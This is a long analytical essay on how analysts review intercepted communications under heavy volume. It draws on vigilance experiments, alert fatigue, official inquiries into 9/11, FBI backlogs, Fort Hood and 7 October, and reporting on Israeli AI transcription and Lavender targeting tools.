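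A bigger difference is that deciding whether a remark is suspicious takes more judgement than recognising a knife. When people sort items that have no clear boundary between them, and nobody tells them whether they are right, they can react to rarity in the opposite way, widening the category to include things they would earlier have let pass. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who learned after each answer that they had been right to say "no" became stricter, while people who got no feedback did not, or even became more lenient.

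Analysts rarely learn whether a call they dismissed mattered. After a month of harmless calls, an analyst might therefore become too suspicious instead of too lax, and start to suspect that ordinary remarks, such as a mention of a cousin, are code. The laboratory results on rarity show that the share of targets affects people's judgement, but they don't settle whether rare targets would make someone who reads conversations more or less suspicious.

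Most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined also used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time. Few used rates below 1%, like those the invented agency's analysts face.

### Alerts that are nearly always false

Computer security analysts do work much like that of the invented agency. They go through alerts from network-monitoring software one by one to find the real attacks. Most alerts are false, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which is about alert triage by language models, cites an interview study of such analysts with "99% false positives" in its title. That figure is close to the invented agency's rate, but it isn't a measurement.

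Real attacks get lost among irrelevant alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the break-in at the American retailer Target, which happened even though a security vendor's software had raised alerts.

Developers now use AI to reduce the number of alerts analysts have to read. Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks, links or explains alerts. *CORTEX* divides the job among several language models, which must base their decisions on evidence they fetch with other tools. The paper also describes an older kind of system that imitates analysts' past decisions and closes harmless-looking alerts by itself, reportedly with few misses. But a system that learns from what tired analysts dismissed will also learn their mistakes, and those mistakes won't count as misses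 if the same analysts' decisions are used to test it.

Hospitals have the best figures on how people respond to alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. One large medical centre gave its staff an average of 48 alerts per admission and later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. It withdrew the system and brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts, which the staff accepted more readily.

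*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* stresses that a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians ignore good warnings. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure, and their most common reason was that they would measure it again. If 8 of every 100 alerts matter and a doctor overrides 87, the 13 that the doctor acts on could include all 8 or none. A random choice of 13 would include about one. Similarly, an agency can't tell whether analysts are rejecting important calls just by counting how often they reject flagged ones.

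There is less direct evidence on the true alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook warnings that would have prevented harm. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses in British hospitals who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10, but they judged their own vigilance. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and in some cases staff had switched the alarms off.

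Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. An analyst following one phone number may do the same with a flag about a different one.

An alert that points to the wrong place can also do harm. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional airport screeners with software that drew a red frame around possible explosives. When the frame marked something harmless in a bag that also contained a knife, the screeners missed more knives. Software that highlights one sentence of a long transcript could similarly cause an analyst to miss a more important one.

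### What a filter changes for its reader

Without a filter, one intercept in 10,000 matters at the invented agency, which is rarer than the items that players of the phone game mostly missed. The first filter raises the share to about one in 106, roughly the share of cancers in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists found 70% of those cancers, and the invented analysts recognise the same share of the important intercepts they read. If the filter could raise the share to one in two, and the analysts improved as much as the radiologists did, they would recognise 88%. If that filter also passed 95% of the important intercepts, the analysts would find about 84 out of 100 instead of 66 or 67. A filter therefore helps analysts both by giving them less to read and by giving them more reason to expect something important.

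But a flag is also a sign that an item deserves attention, and each false one gives analysts a reason to take the next less seriously. Even with the improved filter, ten out of eleven items that reach the analysts (about 91%) are useless, nearly the same as the share of insignificant alerts at the medical centre that withdrew its system.

The medical centre responded by sending fewer alerts. If its new version kept all the useful ones, about four of the remaining 12 per admission would matter. An agency can also make its filter stricter, but it then loses the calls that the filter rejects, while a doctor who no longer gets a warning about a drug can still look the drug up.

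## Official inquiries into intercepts that were missed or misjudged

Researchers can count volunteers' mistakes in experiments because they planted the right answers. Intelligence agencies often learn of their own mistakes only after an attack, when an official inquiry searches the files to establish who had what information, and when. Such inquiries followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the shooting at Fort Hood in 2009 and Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023. US auditors have also measured a backlog of recordings at the FBI.

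For each item in these cases, it helps to ask whether the agency collected it and whether it was read in time, understood, linked to related items, and acted on. No language model processed the intercepts in the American cases before people read them, so those cases show how human review fails on its own.

### Two messages on 10 September 2001

The day before the attacks on New York and Washington, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic. According to CNN (2002), one said "the match begins tomorrow" and the other "Tomorrow is zero day". The NSA translated them on 12 September. Buncombe (2002) reported in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* that the speakers were al-Qaeda associates in Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia, and that the messages counted as "high priority" but not "top priority".

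The English wording is uncertain. Pincus and Priest's *NSA Sent a Warning on Eve of 9/11* gave the first message as "The match is about to begin", which contains no date. Both versions came from officials, so the difference may come from the translation or from somebody's memory of it.

The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), by the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress, found that the NSA intercepted communications between 8 and 10 September 2001 that pointed to possible terrorist activity, but did not translate them until after the attacks. It also found translation backlogs across the agencies and a readiness level of only 30% in the languages most important to counterterrorism. On this evidence, the obvious remedy was to employ more linguists.

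In *Statement for the Record*, Hayden (2002), the NSA's director, disputed how much an earlier translation would have achieved. He told the inquiry that the messages gave no time, place or method and did not mention aircraft. The NSA had already reported more than 30 warnings that summer that something was imminent, and none had matched an attack. A translation on 10 September would have added one more. After 30 warnings in a row have come to nothing, the chance that the next one is real is at most about 10% by a standard statistical rule, and a best guess would be nearer 3%. Even 3% is a lot when thousands of lives are at stake, but officials could not have used the messages to decide what to protect.

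Hayden added that the speakers might have been talking about something else, such as the killing the day before of Ahmad Shah Massoud, who led the main Afghan force fighting the Taliban. Hayden also asked, without answering, whether the NSA processed such calls newest first or oldest first, and whether the order changed at 8:46 a.m. on 11 September, when the first aircraft struck. If it did, the two-day delay is a poor guide to how long the messages would normally have waited, which might have been much longer.

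Hayden was defending his own agency, but the Joint Inquiry, which criticised the NSA on several counts, agreed with his central point that none of the intelligence the agencies held identified the time, place and nature of the attacks.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described a similar situation forty years earlier in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of 1941. She used "signal" to mean evidence that points to a particular danger, and "noise" to mean the irrelevant or misleading material around it. In her account, the United States had plenty of signals before Pearl Harbor, but they were hard to pick out because so much other evidence pointed elsewhere.

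In her terms, the 30 earlier warnings of 2001 were noise, although each must have looked like a signal when it arrived. Such noise is much harder to remove than chatter about the weather. A good filter or a good language model would have passed all 30 to an analyst, because each was a message about an imminent event from someone of interest.

### Items that people read but did not connect

The Joint Inquiry also found failures that had little to do with translation. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, entered the United States. The agencies then learned that a man called "Khaled" had been in touch with a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but they did not know where he was. They reported some of this information but omitted some because they judged it unrelated to terrorism. They worked out only after the attacks that Khaled was al-Mihdhar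 and that he had made contact from inside the United States.

Someone had read these items and may even have judged each one sensibly. They were important because of the caller's location, which the transcripts did not include, so reading any one of them more carefully would not have revealed it.

In a smaller lapse, the NSA did not pass on information it received in early 1999 that associated al-Hazmi's full name with al-Qaeda. Hayden called the content unexceptional and argued that perfect handling would have added only a surname to what other agencies knew by early 2000. He may be right about that item, but an official needs a surname to put someone on a watchlist. The CIA had its own information about the two men's travel and watchlisted neither of them.

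A CIA officer later testified that the many people involved either didn't notice that the information had become important enough to report or assumed that somebody had already reported it. After the attacks, the CIA reviewed more than 1,500 reports that it had never given to the State Department for watchlisting. It identified 150 suspected terrorists in them and added 58 to the watchlist. That is about one suspect for every ten reports, a far higher rate than in the invented agency's discard pile. The rate was high because CIA officers had already judged these reports worth writing, but had then done nothing further with the names.

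### The FBI's untranslated recordings

Inside the United States, the FBI records foreign-language calls under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists. FBI linguists hear these calls first and decide what agents and analysts will see. The number of calls the linguists never heard proved surprisingly hard to determine.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) put the backlog at 123,638 hours of audio in languages associated with terrorism, built up between October 2001 and December 2003. The same office's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) used a different method and reduced the figure for the same date by four-fifths, though the FBI's own figure was even smaller.

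| Method of counting | Date | Unreviewed counterterrorism audio | Share of audio collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| By language | December 2003 | 123,638 hours | 20% |
| By case | December 2003 | 24,786 hours | 7% |
| By case, after the FBI's corrections | April 2004 | 4,086 hours | 1% |

Most of the hours that disappeared between the first two rows seem to have moved to the counterintelligence column. Counting by language puts every call in a language such as Arabic under counterterrorism, including calls recorded in investigations of foreign spies. When the auditors counted by case instead, unreviewed counterintelligence audio rose from 370,840 hours to 453,787. The combined total changed little, from 499,611 hours to 478,573.

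The FBI's corrections removed recordings that two offices had both counted, recordings from closed cases, and material collected from the wrong source because of technical faults. Removing these is reasonable for estimating how much work remains, but less so for measuring how much the FBI never heard, since a case can close because nobody listened to the call that would have kept it open. The auditors also warned that field offices compiled the data by hand and that all the totals were imprecise.

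The backlog was growing by every measure. By March 2005, the two counts by case had risen to 38,514 and 8,354 hours, and the total for terrorism and espionage together had reached 707,742 hours, or 27% of everything recorded since late 2001.

#### Linguists, storage and delay

The FBI tried to keep up by hiring more linguists. After its director appealed for them in September 2001, more than 20,000 people applied within a month, but by April 2004 the bureau had hired 626. Vetting eliminated more than nine in ten of the applicants processed, and those who passed waited about 13 months.

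A rough calculation suggests that the number of linguists was only part of the problem. The FBI's planning standard was that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. By that standard, the terrorism and espionage material collected in the 2004 budget year needed about 820 full-time linguists. The FBI had about 1,200 linguists, but two-thirds were contractors who worked an average of 29 hours a week on such cases, so the total was equivalent to roughly 980 full-time workers. That would have been enough, except that linguists also worked on criminal cases and interviews, and a Farsi linguist with spare time can't review a backlog in Pashto. The example of the invented agency leaves out the language problem because it treats the twenty analysts as interchangeable.

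When storage filled up, the FBI's computer systems automatically deleted older recordings, sometimes before a linguist had reviewed them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that three of the eight offices it tested might have lost al-Qaeda recordings in this way. Copies were archived on disks but not marked to show whether anyone had listened to them, and staff would not have known there was anything to retrieve.

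Some intercepts reached translators late. FBI policy required al-Qaeda intercepts to be reviewed within 12 hours. Of the 1,382 al-Qaeda recordings that field offices sent to the translation centre at headquarters in April 2004, 36% took more than 12 hours to arrive, and more than one in ten took over two weeks. A year later, senior officials told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that the deadline was no longer policy, because not every al-Qaeda case was of the highest priority.

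#### The FBI's reply

The FBI answered that it never meant to translate everything. Its equipment could not reliably screen out "white noise" and unintelligible sound, and in many espionage cases it stored recordings to return to if other information made them interesting. It believed that these two kinds of recording explained most of the counterintelligence backlog, but it could not quantify or verify this. The FBI's *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) also cited the auditors' finding that none of the counterterrorism backlog was in its highest-priority cases.

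This is a fair defence of triage in general. An agency with too few readers should start with its most important cases, and linguists don't need to review recordings of static. But 72% of the counterterrorism backlog was in cases of the second-highest priority, and the NSA's messages of 10 September were likewise rated "high priority" rather than "top priority". An agency sets priorities based on what it already believes about its targets, so surprises are likely to come from lower down the list.

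The FBI could have tested part of its claim fairly cheaply by having linguists listen to a random 1,000 hours of the backlog. This would have taken one linguist, or a few who together knew the right languages, about a year of working time in total, and would have shown whether most of the backlog was noise. It would have been weaker evidence about whether the backlog held anything vital. Even if the sample contained nothing important, up to about three hours in every 1,000 might still matter, or about 2,100 of the backlog's 707,742 hours.

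A later audit found that the problem persisted. According to Privacy SOS, a campaign website, the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of 4.8 million hours of audio, and 1.1 million of those hours came from counterintelligence. The bureau also had fewer linguists than in 2005. According to Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*, the FBI failed to review 31% of the electronic files it collected between 2006 and 2008. The FBI replied that it was reducing the backlog and still trying to hire, according to Benton's *FBI Slow to Review Intercepted Communications*.

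Speech recognition and machine translation would help more here than in any of the other cases. Even software that could only tell static, English and Arabic apart would have saved many hours of skilled listening. In 2002 the FBI had already set up a separate facility where people who spoke only English reviewed recordings that turned out to contain no foreign language.

### Eighteen messages before the Fort Hood shooting

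On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. Over the previous year the FBI had intercepted 16 messages from him to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical preacher in Yemen, and two replies. The Webster Commission, an independent inquiry led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, could trace each message from the moment it arrived.

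Hasan's case is the most useful of the four for judging human review, because an FBI agent or an analyst in San Diego, and sometimes both, read every message. The messages were in English, so nobody had to wait for a linguist.

Between Hasan's first message in December 2008 and his last in June 2009, the two men reviewed 7,143 documents from the Aulaqi investigation, about one in 400 of which was Hasan's correspondence. (Elsewhere in its report, the commission gives the total as nearly 8,000.) They averaged 65 to 70 documents each working day, rising to 132 in some periods. The analyst called it a "crushing volume".

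The agent spent about three hours a day on this work. To read everything, he had under three minutes per document on an average day, and about 80 seconds when the load reached 132 documents. He also had to decide whether each document was relevant, whether it needed translation and whether it was protected as a conversation with a lawyer. The commission cites research in which trained reviewers found only about 75% of the relevant documents and agreed with each other about 75% of the time.

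#### What the readers made of them

Hasan's first message asked whether Aulaqi would regard Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow American soldiers as martyrs. The analyst noticed it at once, and the agent marked it as a "Product of Interest". The second message, about Iran and Muslim unity, arrived on 1 January, and the agent marked it as of no interest. A few days later, the agent searched for a reply to the first message and came across the second one again. This time he knew who had written it, and he included it in a warning to colleagues.

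He did not have that advantage again. The FBI's database did not connect messages from the same sender, so a reviewer had to connect them from memory, from notes or by running a search. The analyst kept a spreadsheet of people to watch, but did not add Hasan, who was not the target of their investigation. So the two men judged Hasan's other 14 messages and Aulaqi's two replies one at a time, without linking them to the warning.

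Read in that way, each message had an innocent explanation. The reviewers thought Hasan was offering money for the upkeep of Aulaqi's website. In May 2009 Hasan wrote about a speaker who defended suicide bombing. The agent dismissed the message as an account of someone else's opinion, although Hasan had added that the logic "seems to make sense to me".

Searching was unreliable too. When the commission ran a full-text search for Hasan's email address, it found only nine of the 18 messages. Messages sent through Aulaqi's website had extra characters attached to the address, so the search engine did not recognise it. A search by participant found all 18. An investigator who ran only the full-text search would have had no reason to suspect that there were more.

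#### How the lead stalled

On 7 January 2009 the FBI's San Diego office sent Hasan's first two messages to its Washington office as a "lead", a request to look into someone. The lead was routine and discretionary, which left Washington to decide what to do. San Diego also decided against a wider report to other agencies because a colleague misread a personnel record that described Hasan as a "Comm Officer". The abbreviation meant commissioned officer, but the colleague took it to mean communications officer, someone who might be able to read such reports and discover the investigation.

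A supervisor in Washington opened the lead after nearly 50 days and gave it to an investigator on loan from the Defense Department. The investigator opened it 90 days later, on the day it was due, and finished in four hours. Hasan's Army files contained praise for his research on Islam and military service, so the messages looked like part of his work. The investigator did not search the database that held Hasan's later messages because he did not know it existed. He and his supervisor decided not to interview Hasan, partly to protect the Aulaqi investigation and partly to avoid harming Hasan's career.

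They answered that Washington had reviewed FBI databases and that Hasan's messages were "to date, unanswered". Aulaqi had replied twice by then. Winter (2012) told Congress on the commission's behalf, in *Lessons from Fort Hood*, that the database also held 12 more messages from Hasan. The Washington supervisor later said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen them all.

The San Diego agent thought the check was "slim". He had a colleague ask Washington why it had not done more, but did not call the supervisor there, whom he knew, or take the matter to his own superiors. Washington offered to look again if San Diego had more information. San Diego had more but assumed Washington had already seen it. In Winter's words, the two offices "effectively disowned responsibility for the lead".

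The commission blamed the system more than the people. Nobody checked the two reviewers' decisions, no rule settled which office owned a lead, and no policy set a deadline for opening a routine lead. The FBI had already written a checklist that would have required a search of the right database, but it took effect ten days after the shooting.

Some of the later fixes would not have changed the outcome. In 2010 the FBI changed the database to link certain emails automatically, but the commission found that this would have missed Hasan's first seven messages because they came through the website. The FBI also abolished discretionary leads, but the staff involved told the commission that they would have done the same work under the new rules.

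### A plan in hand before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli military published summaries of its own inquiries in February 2025. According to these summaries, Israeli intelligence had collected fragments like those in the Hasan case and also a description of the attack itself, which is much rarer.

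Over several years, military intelligence had obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a large raid. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that one version, which Israeli officials called "Jericho Wall", ran to about 40 pages and had reached them more than a year before the attack. It described largely the same methods that Hamas used on the day: a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot.

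The same newspaper reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza replied that the scenario was imaginary and advised her to wait. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras had also reported unusual training.

Senior officers discounted the warnings because they thought Hamas was deterred, preferred calm and money for Gaza to a war, and could not carry out an operation on this scale. They therefore saw the plan as an aspiration and the exercises as a show of readiness. They also relied on the border fence and its sensors, and were more worried about Iran and its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon.

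The same beliefs influenced decisions in the last hours before the attack. That night, intelligence officers noticed that Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards, among other signs. Senior commanders discussed the signs early in the morning. Similar activity had passed without an attack before, and they settled on less alarming explanations, such as an exercise. They left further decisions for later in the day, but the attack began at about 6:30 a.m.

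These findings are more limited than the American ones because the military was examining itself and published its conclusions without most of the intelligence behind them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how clear the warnings looked beside everything else officers were reading.

#### The official dissenters

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack, although Israeli military intelligence had received many warnings. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed a fixed belief among intelligence chiefs that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. To guard against similar mistakes, military intelligence then set up a small internal devil's advocate unit to argue against the prevailing assessment.

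The unit still existed in 2023, but the belief that Hamas was deterred persisted. An inherent weakness of such a unit is that a commander learns very little from disagreement by staff whose job is to disagree. If they object to every assessment, their objection to the one wrong assessment looks like all the others. The Unit 8200 analyst's warning deserved more weight because she had no duty to contradict anyone and was pointing to particular evidence.

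An agency could now use a language model to write the opposing case for every report, at almost no cost. But it would run into the same difficulty sooner, because busy readers would quickly learn to skip a paragraph that appears every time.

### Volume, linking, ownership and belief

The cases break down at different points, and more reading time would have repaired only some of them.

| Item | Read in time? | Linked to related items? | Where it failed |
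|---|---|---|---|
| NSA messages of 10 September 2001 | No | No | Volume, and perhaps too little detail to act on |
| "Khaled" and the facility in the Middle East | Yes | No | Linking |
| FBI recordings | No | No | Volume, storage and delay |
| Hasan's messages | Yes | Only the first two | Linking and ownership |
| Hamas's attack plan | Yes | Yes, by an analyst | Belief |

Language models can help most with failures caused by volume. A model could have translated the NSA's messages within minutes, though an analyst might still have added them to a list of 30 similar ones.

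Ordinary software can do some of the linking. A program that grouped messages by sender would have put Hasan's correspondence on one page in 2009 without analyzing what he wrote. Language models can also suggest that two differently spelt names belong to one man, or that messages about money and martyrdom form a pattern, but they would propose many false links that somebody would have to check. If a caller's location is missing from the data, as in the "Khaled" case, a model can only guess at it.

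Heavy volume also makes linking harder, so the two failures partly overlap. The commission thought San Diego's workflow encouraged reviewers to move on to the next document rather than look back. The database also discouraged looking back, because searches took 20 seconds or more and sometimes failed, and an analyst with 130 documents to clear has a strong reason not to wait.

Better reading of the intercepts would not have settled which office was responsible for Hasan. A better filter could even make matters worse by producing more leads for offices that already take 50 days to open one. Assigning a named owner and a deadline takes little effort, but it works only if the owner has time to meet the deadline.

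Belief is the hardest to repair with more information. The reason can be put in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the threat is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose an officer puts the odds that Hamas is about to invade at 1 to 1,000, then learns of an exercise that matches the plan. If such an exercise is ten times as likely before a real attack as at other times, the odds rise to 1 to 100. Two more independent pieces of equally strong evidence would raise them to 1 to 1. But suppose the officer thinks Hamas would rehearse anyway, to impress its supporters. The exercise is then about as likely whether or not an attack is coming, so the odds stay where they were, and ten more exercises won't move them. The officer may have reasoned consistently from a mistaken view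 of what Hamas wanted, and has not ignored or misread the evidence.

For the same reason, a fully accurate summary might have changed nothing in Israel, where the people who received the warning understood it.

### How clear the signals were at the time

Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of obscure historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than those who didn't, and they hardly noticed that knowing it had influenced them. This is called hindsight bias, and anyone who reads "Tomorrow is zero day" today has it. Hayden complained to Congress about people "second-guessing an obscure intercept" that might make more sense later than when it arrived.

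The Webster Commission tried to judge the FBI only on what it could have known at the time. The commission read all 184 surviving emails that Hasan sent or received on his private account in the two weeks before the shooting. One, to his brother, was about debts and what to do with his property if he died. Hasan was about to leave for Afghanistan, and the commission concluded that the email would raise suspicion "only in hindsight". Nothing else in the account would have warned of an imminent attack.

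Hindsight can easily distort a judgement about what a message meant, such as the one about suicide bombing. It has much less effect on the finding that a lead lay unopened for 50 days and then for another 90, or that an office reported searching its databases without searching the relevant one, because those would have been faults even if Hasan had been harmless.

An agency could measure how workload affects judgements of meaning by mixing Hasan's messages, with the names changed, into several thousand ordinary documents. It could then count how many reviewers who knew nothing of the case picked out the messages while reading 70 documents a day.

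Hindsight bias affects how investigators read a case, but the choice of cases creates a separate problem. Commissions don't study a lead that took 140 days to open if the man it concerned never hurt anyone. An inquiry can therefore show that a procedure can fail, and how, but not how often. Suppose that 1,000 people write to a preacher like Aulaqi, that the FBI spends four hours checking each of them, and that one later commits murder. The inquiry will find that the check was too short. It won't examine the 999 cases in which four hours were enough, including those in which a longer check would have wasted a week of an investigator's time and perhaps damaged an innocent person's career.

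A San Diego colleague recalled a call at the time in which the Washington investigator made a similar point, saying that the office didn't interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites. The investigator did not remember the call. Many people asked Aulaqi about divorce or fasting. After the shooting, the FBI began automatically opening checks on certain people, on grounds that the public report does not disclose. The commission supported this for the period after Aulaqi became notorious, but thought the same rule would have conflicted with civil liberties before then.

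Successes are even harder to count. Hayden said that signals intelligence had thwarted numerous attacks, but he could not describe them in public, and an agency that prevents an attack can't always prove that it would have happened. The audits of the FBI's recordings avoid the bias of studying only failures, because they covered the whole programme. However, they give the number of unheard hours without showing whether any of them mattered.

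At least part of the missing comparison exists for Fort Hood. The San Diego office had sent other offices similar leads about people who contacted Aulaqi. The commission's report counts the leads the investigation produced, but the FBI blacked out the number in the public version.

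## Reporting on AI-assisted intelligence and targeting in Gaza

During the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli soldiers used software to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls, and other software to suggest people and buildings to bomb. The army has not published records of how soldiers checked the results. The evidence comes from soldiers and former officers who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously, and from the army's replies.

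### A chatbot built from intercepted calls

The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine reported in March 2025, with the Guardian and the Hebrew site Local Call, that Unit 8200 had trained a language model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians (*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*). Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and one put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started to use it.

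The unit built its own model because it couldn't get a suitable one elsewhere. OpenAI refused to let it run the model behind ChatGPT on the unit's closed network, and the officer who presented himself as the project's lead said that existing models could handle only standard Arabic. Almost no transcripts of spoken Palestinian Arabic exist online, so even a call in which somebody says they are waiting outside the school was valuable for training the model on how people talk. The Jerusalem Post reports that the training also covered Lebanese dialects and the military vocabulary of armed groups.

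The unit wanted a model that could answer questions about particular people. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists, and the company's co-founder, Ori Goshen, gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. If the model answers yes, a reviewer can play the call it relied on. A wrong "no" is much harder to catch, because somebody would have to search all the calls for evidence of a meeting the model missed.

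Nobody has published an error rate for this model. Speaking about the technology in general, Goshen warned that language models often give answers that make no sense, and Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said such a tool might detect threats that people miss but also draw false connections. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, cites two former senior military leaders on errors in the army's other language software. They said an internal audit had found that some systems for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang.

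The army declined to discuss the model in detail. It told +972 Magazine that professionals lead a "rigorous process" whenever it uses such tools, but did not say whether an Arabic speaker compares the model's answers with the calls.

Smaller language models were already sorting intercepts in the occupied West Bank and translating them into Hebrew. Commanders there could read the results and pick suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic or going through Unit 8200's language centres. One source said a division commander wanted 100 arrests a month. The language centres had been slow, but someone who knew Arabic handled the recordings before commanders saw the results.

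Several sources thought accuracy was a less pressing problem than the number of arrests. A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended, and involves no charge or trial. Without a trial, no defence lawyer can challenge the translation in court, so translation errors are hard to discover.

### Calls stored on Microsoft's cloud

The army also bought commercial tools. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation, found from internal company data that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level just before the attack. The army made heavy use of transcription and translation. One intelligence officer used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to find passages in which people gave each other directions, which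 he could then compare with the army's own systems to work out locations.

Microsoft publicly acknowledged its role in the war nearly three months later, according to Fortune, and said it had so far found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August 2025 the Guardian, Local Call and their partner reported that Unit 8200 stored a huge collection of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Yuval Abraham, who did much of this reporting, writes in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that Microsoft confirmed the finding itself and cut off the unit's access to the technology.

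This is the best-corroborated part of the reporting, because a company with its own records acted on it. The evidence shows that the unit stored the calls, but not how many anyone listened to. An analyst can check a doubtful translation against a stored recording, but storing everybody's calls for that purpose is a severe intrusion on people suspected of nothing.

### How Lavender marked people as militants

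Lavender is a machine-learning program, though not a language model. It looks for traits shared by known militants and scores other people by how closely they match. It is a decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends options but leaves the decision to a person. An officer who used it told the Associated Press that the scores drew on intercepted phone calls and on details such as a person's family tree. Lavender resembles the triage of intercepts in that software ranks a population too large for people to examine, and reviewers see those who score above a threshold.

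The first detailed account was +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender program gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar machine and lists traits that could raise a person's score, such as frequently changing phones or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

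In earlier wars, officers assembled evidence on each proposed human target, normally a senior commander. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target. That included tens of thousands of junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked. Four of the officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

According to this account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

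The 90% is Lavender's precision. With a sample of 400 names, the true figure would probably be between 87% and 93%. But a sample can only be used to estimate how many names are wrong, not to identify them. If 10% of 37,000 were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. The check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the reviewers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result.

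The figure would also change if the threshold changed, and a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the threshold did change. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He also said that when the definition was broad, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

By a rough calculation, Lavender's precision could fall quickly if its threshold were lowered. One of Abraham's sources spoke of about 40,000 suspected militants, which would be 1.7% of the population. If Lavender marked 37,000 people with 90% precision, it wrongly marked only 0.16% of the rest of the population. If a lower threshold raised that share to 1%, it would wrongly mark 22,600 people. Even if it also found all 40,000 militants, more than a third of the names would be wrong.

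### Twenty seconds for each name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked that the person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women, and said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He seems to have had a recording but used it only to identify the speaker's sex. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, "apart from being a stamp of approval." The number of civilians a strike would kill was estimated in a separate step.

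This check could catch a mistake only when the marked person was a woman. Suppose ten of every 100 people are marked by mistake and half of those ten are women. The check would remove five, leaving five errors among 95 names. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would miss all of these. A reviewer who compared the phone user's voice with an earlier recording of the militant might catch some of them, but that would take longer than 20 seconds.

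The officers described constant pressure to go faster. B. recalled his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another source said he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell.

Some of the sources defended the arrangement. One argued that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior fighter, and accepted that some people would die by mistake. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving analyst under pressure may indeed judge worse than a program. That is a reason to use the program to restrain people's judgement, but it would not justify relaxing the check on the program whenever targets ran short.

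### The army's denial and the later accounts

The army rejected this description. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* quotes a statement in which the army also said that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack.

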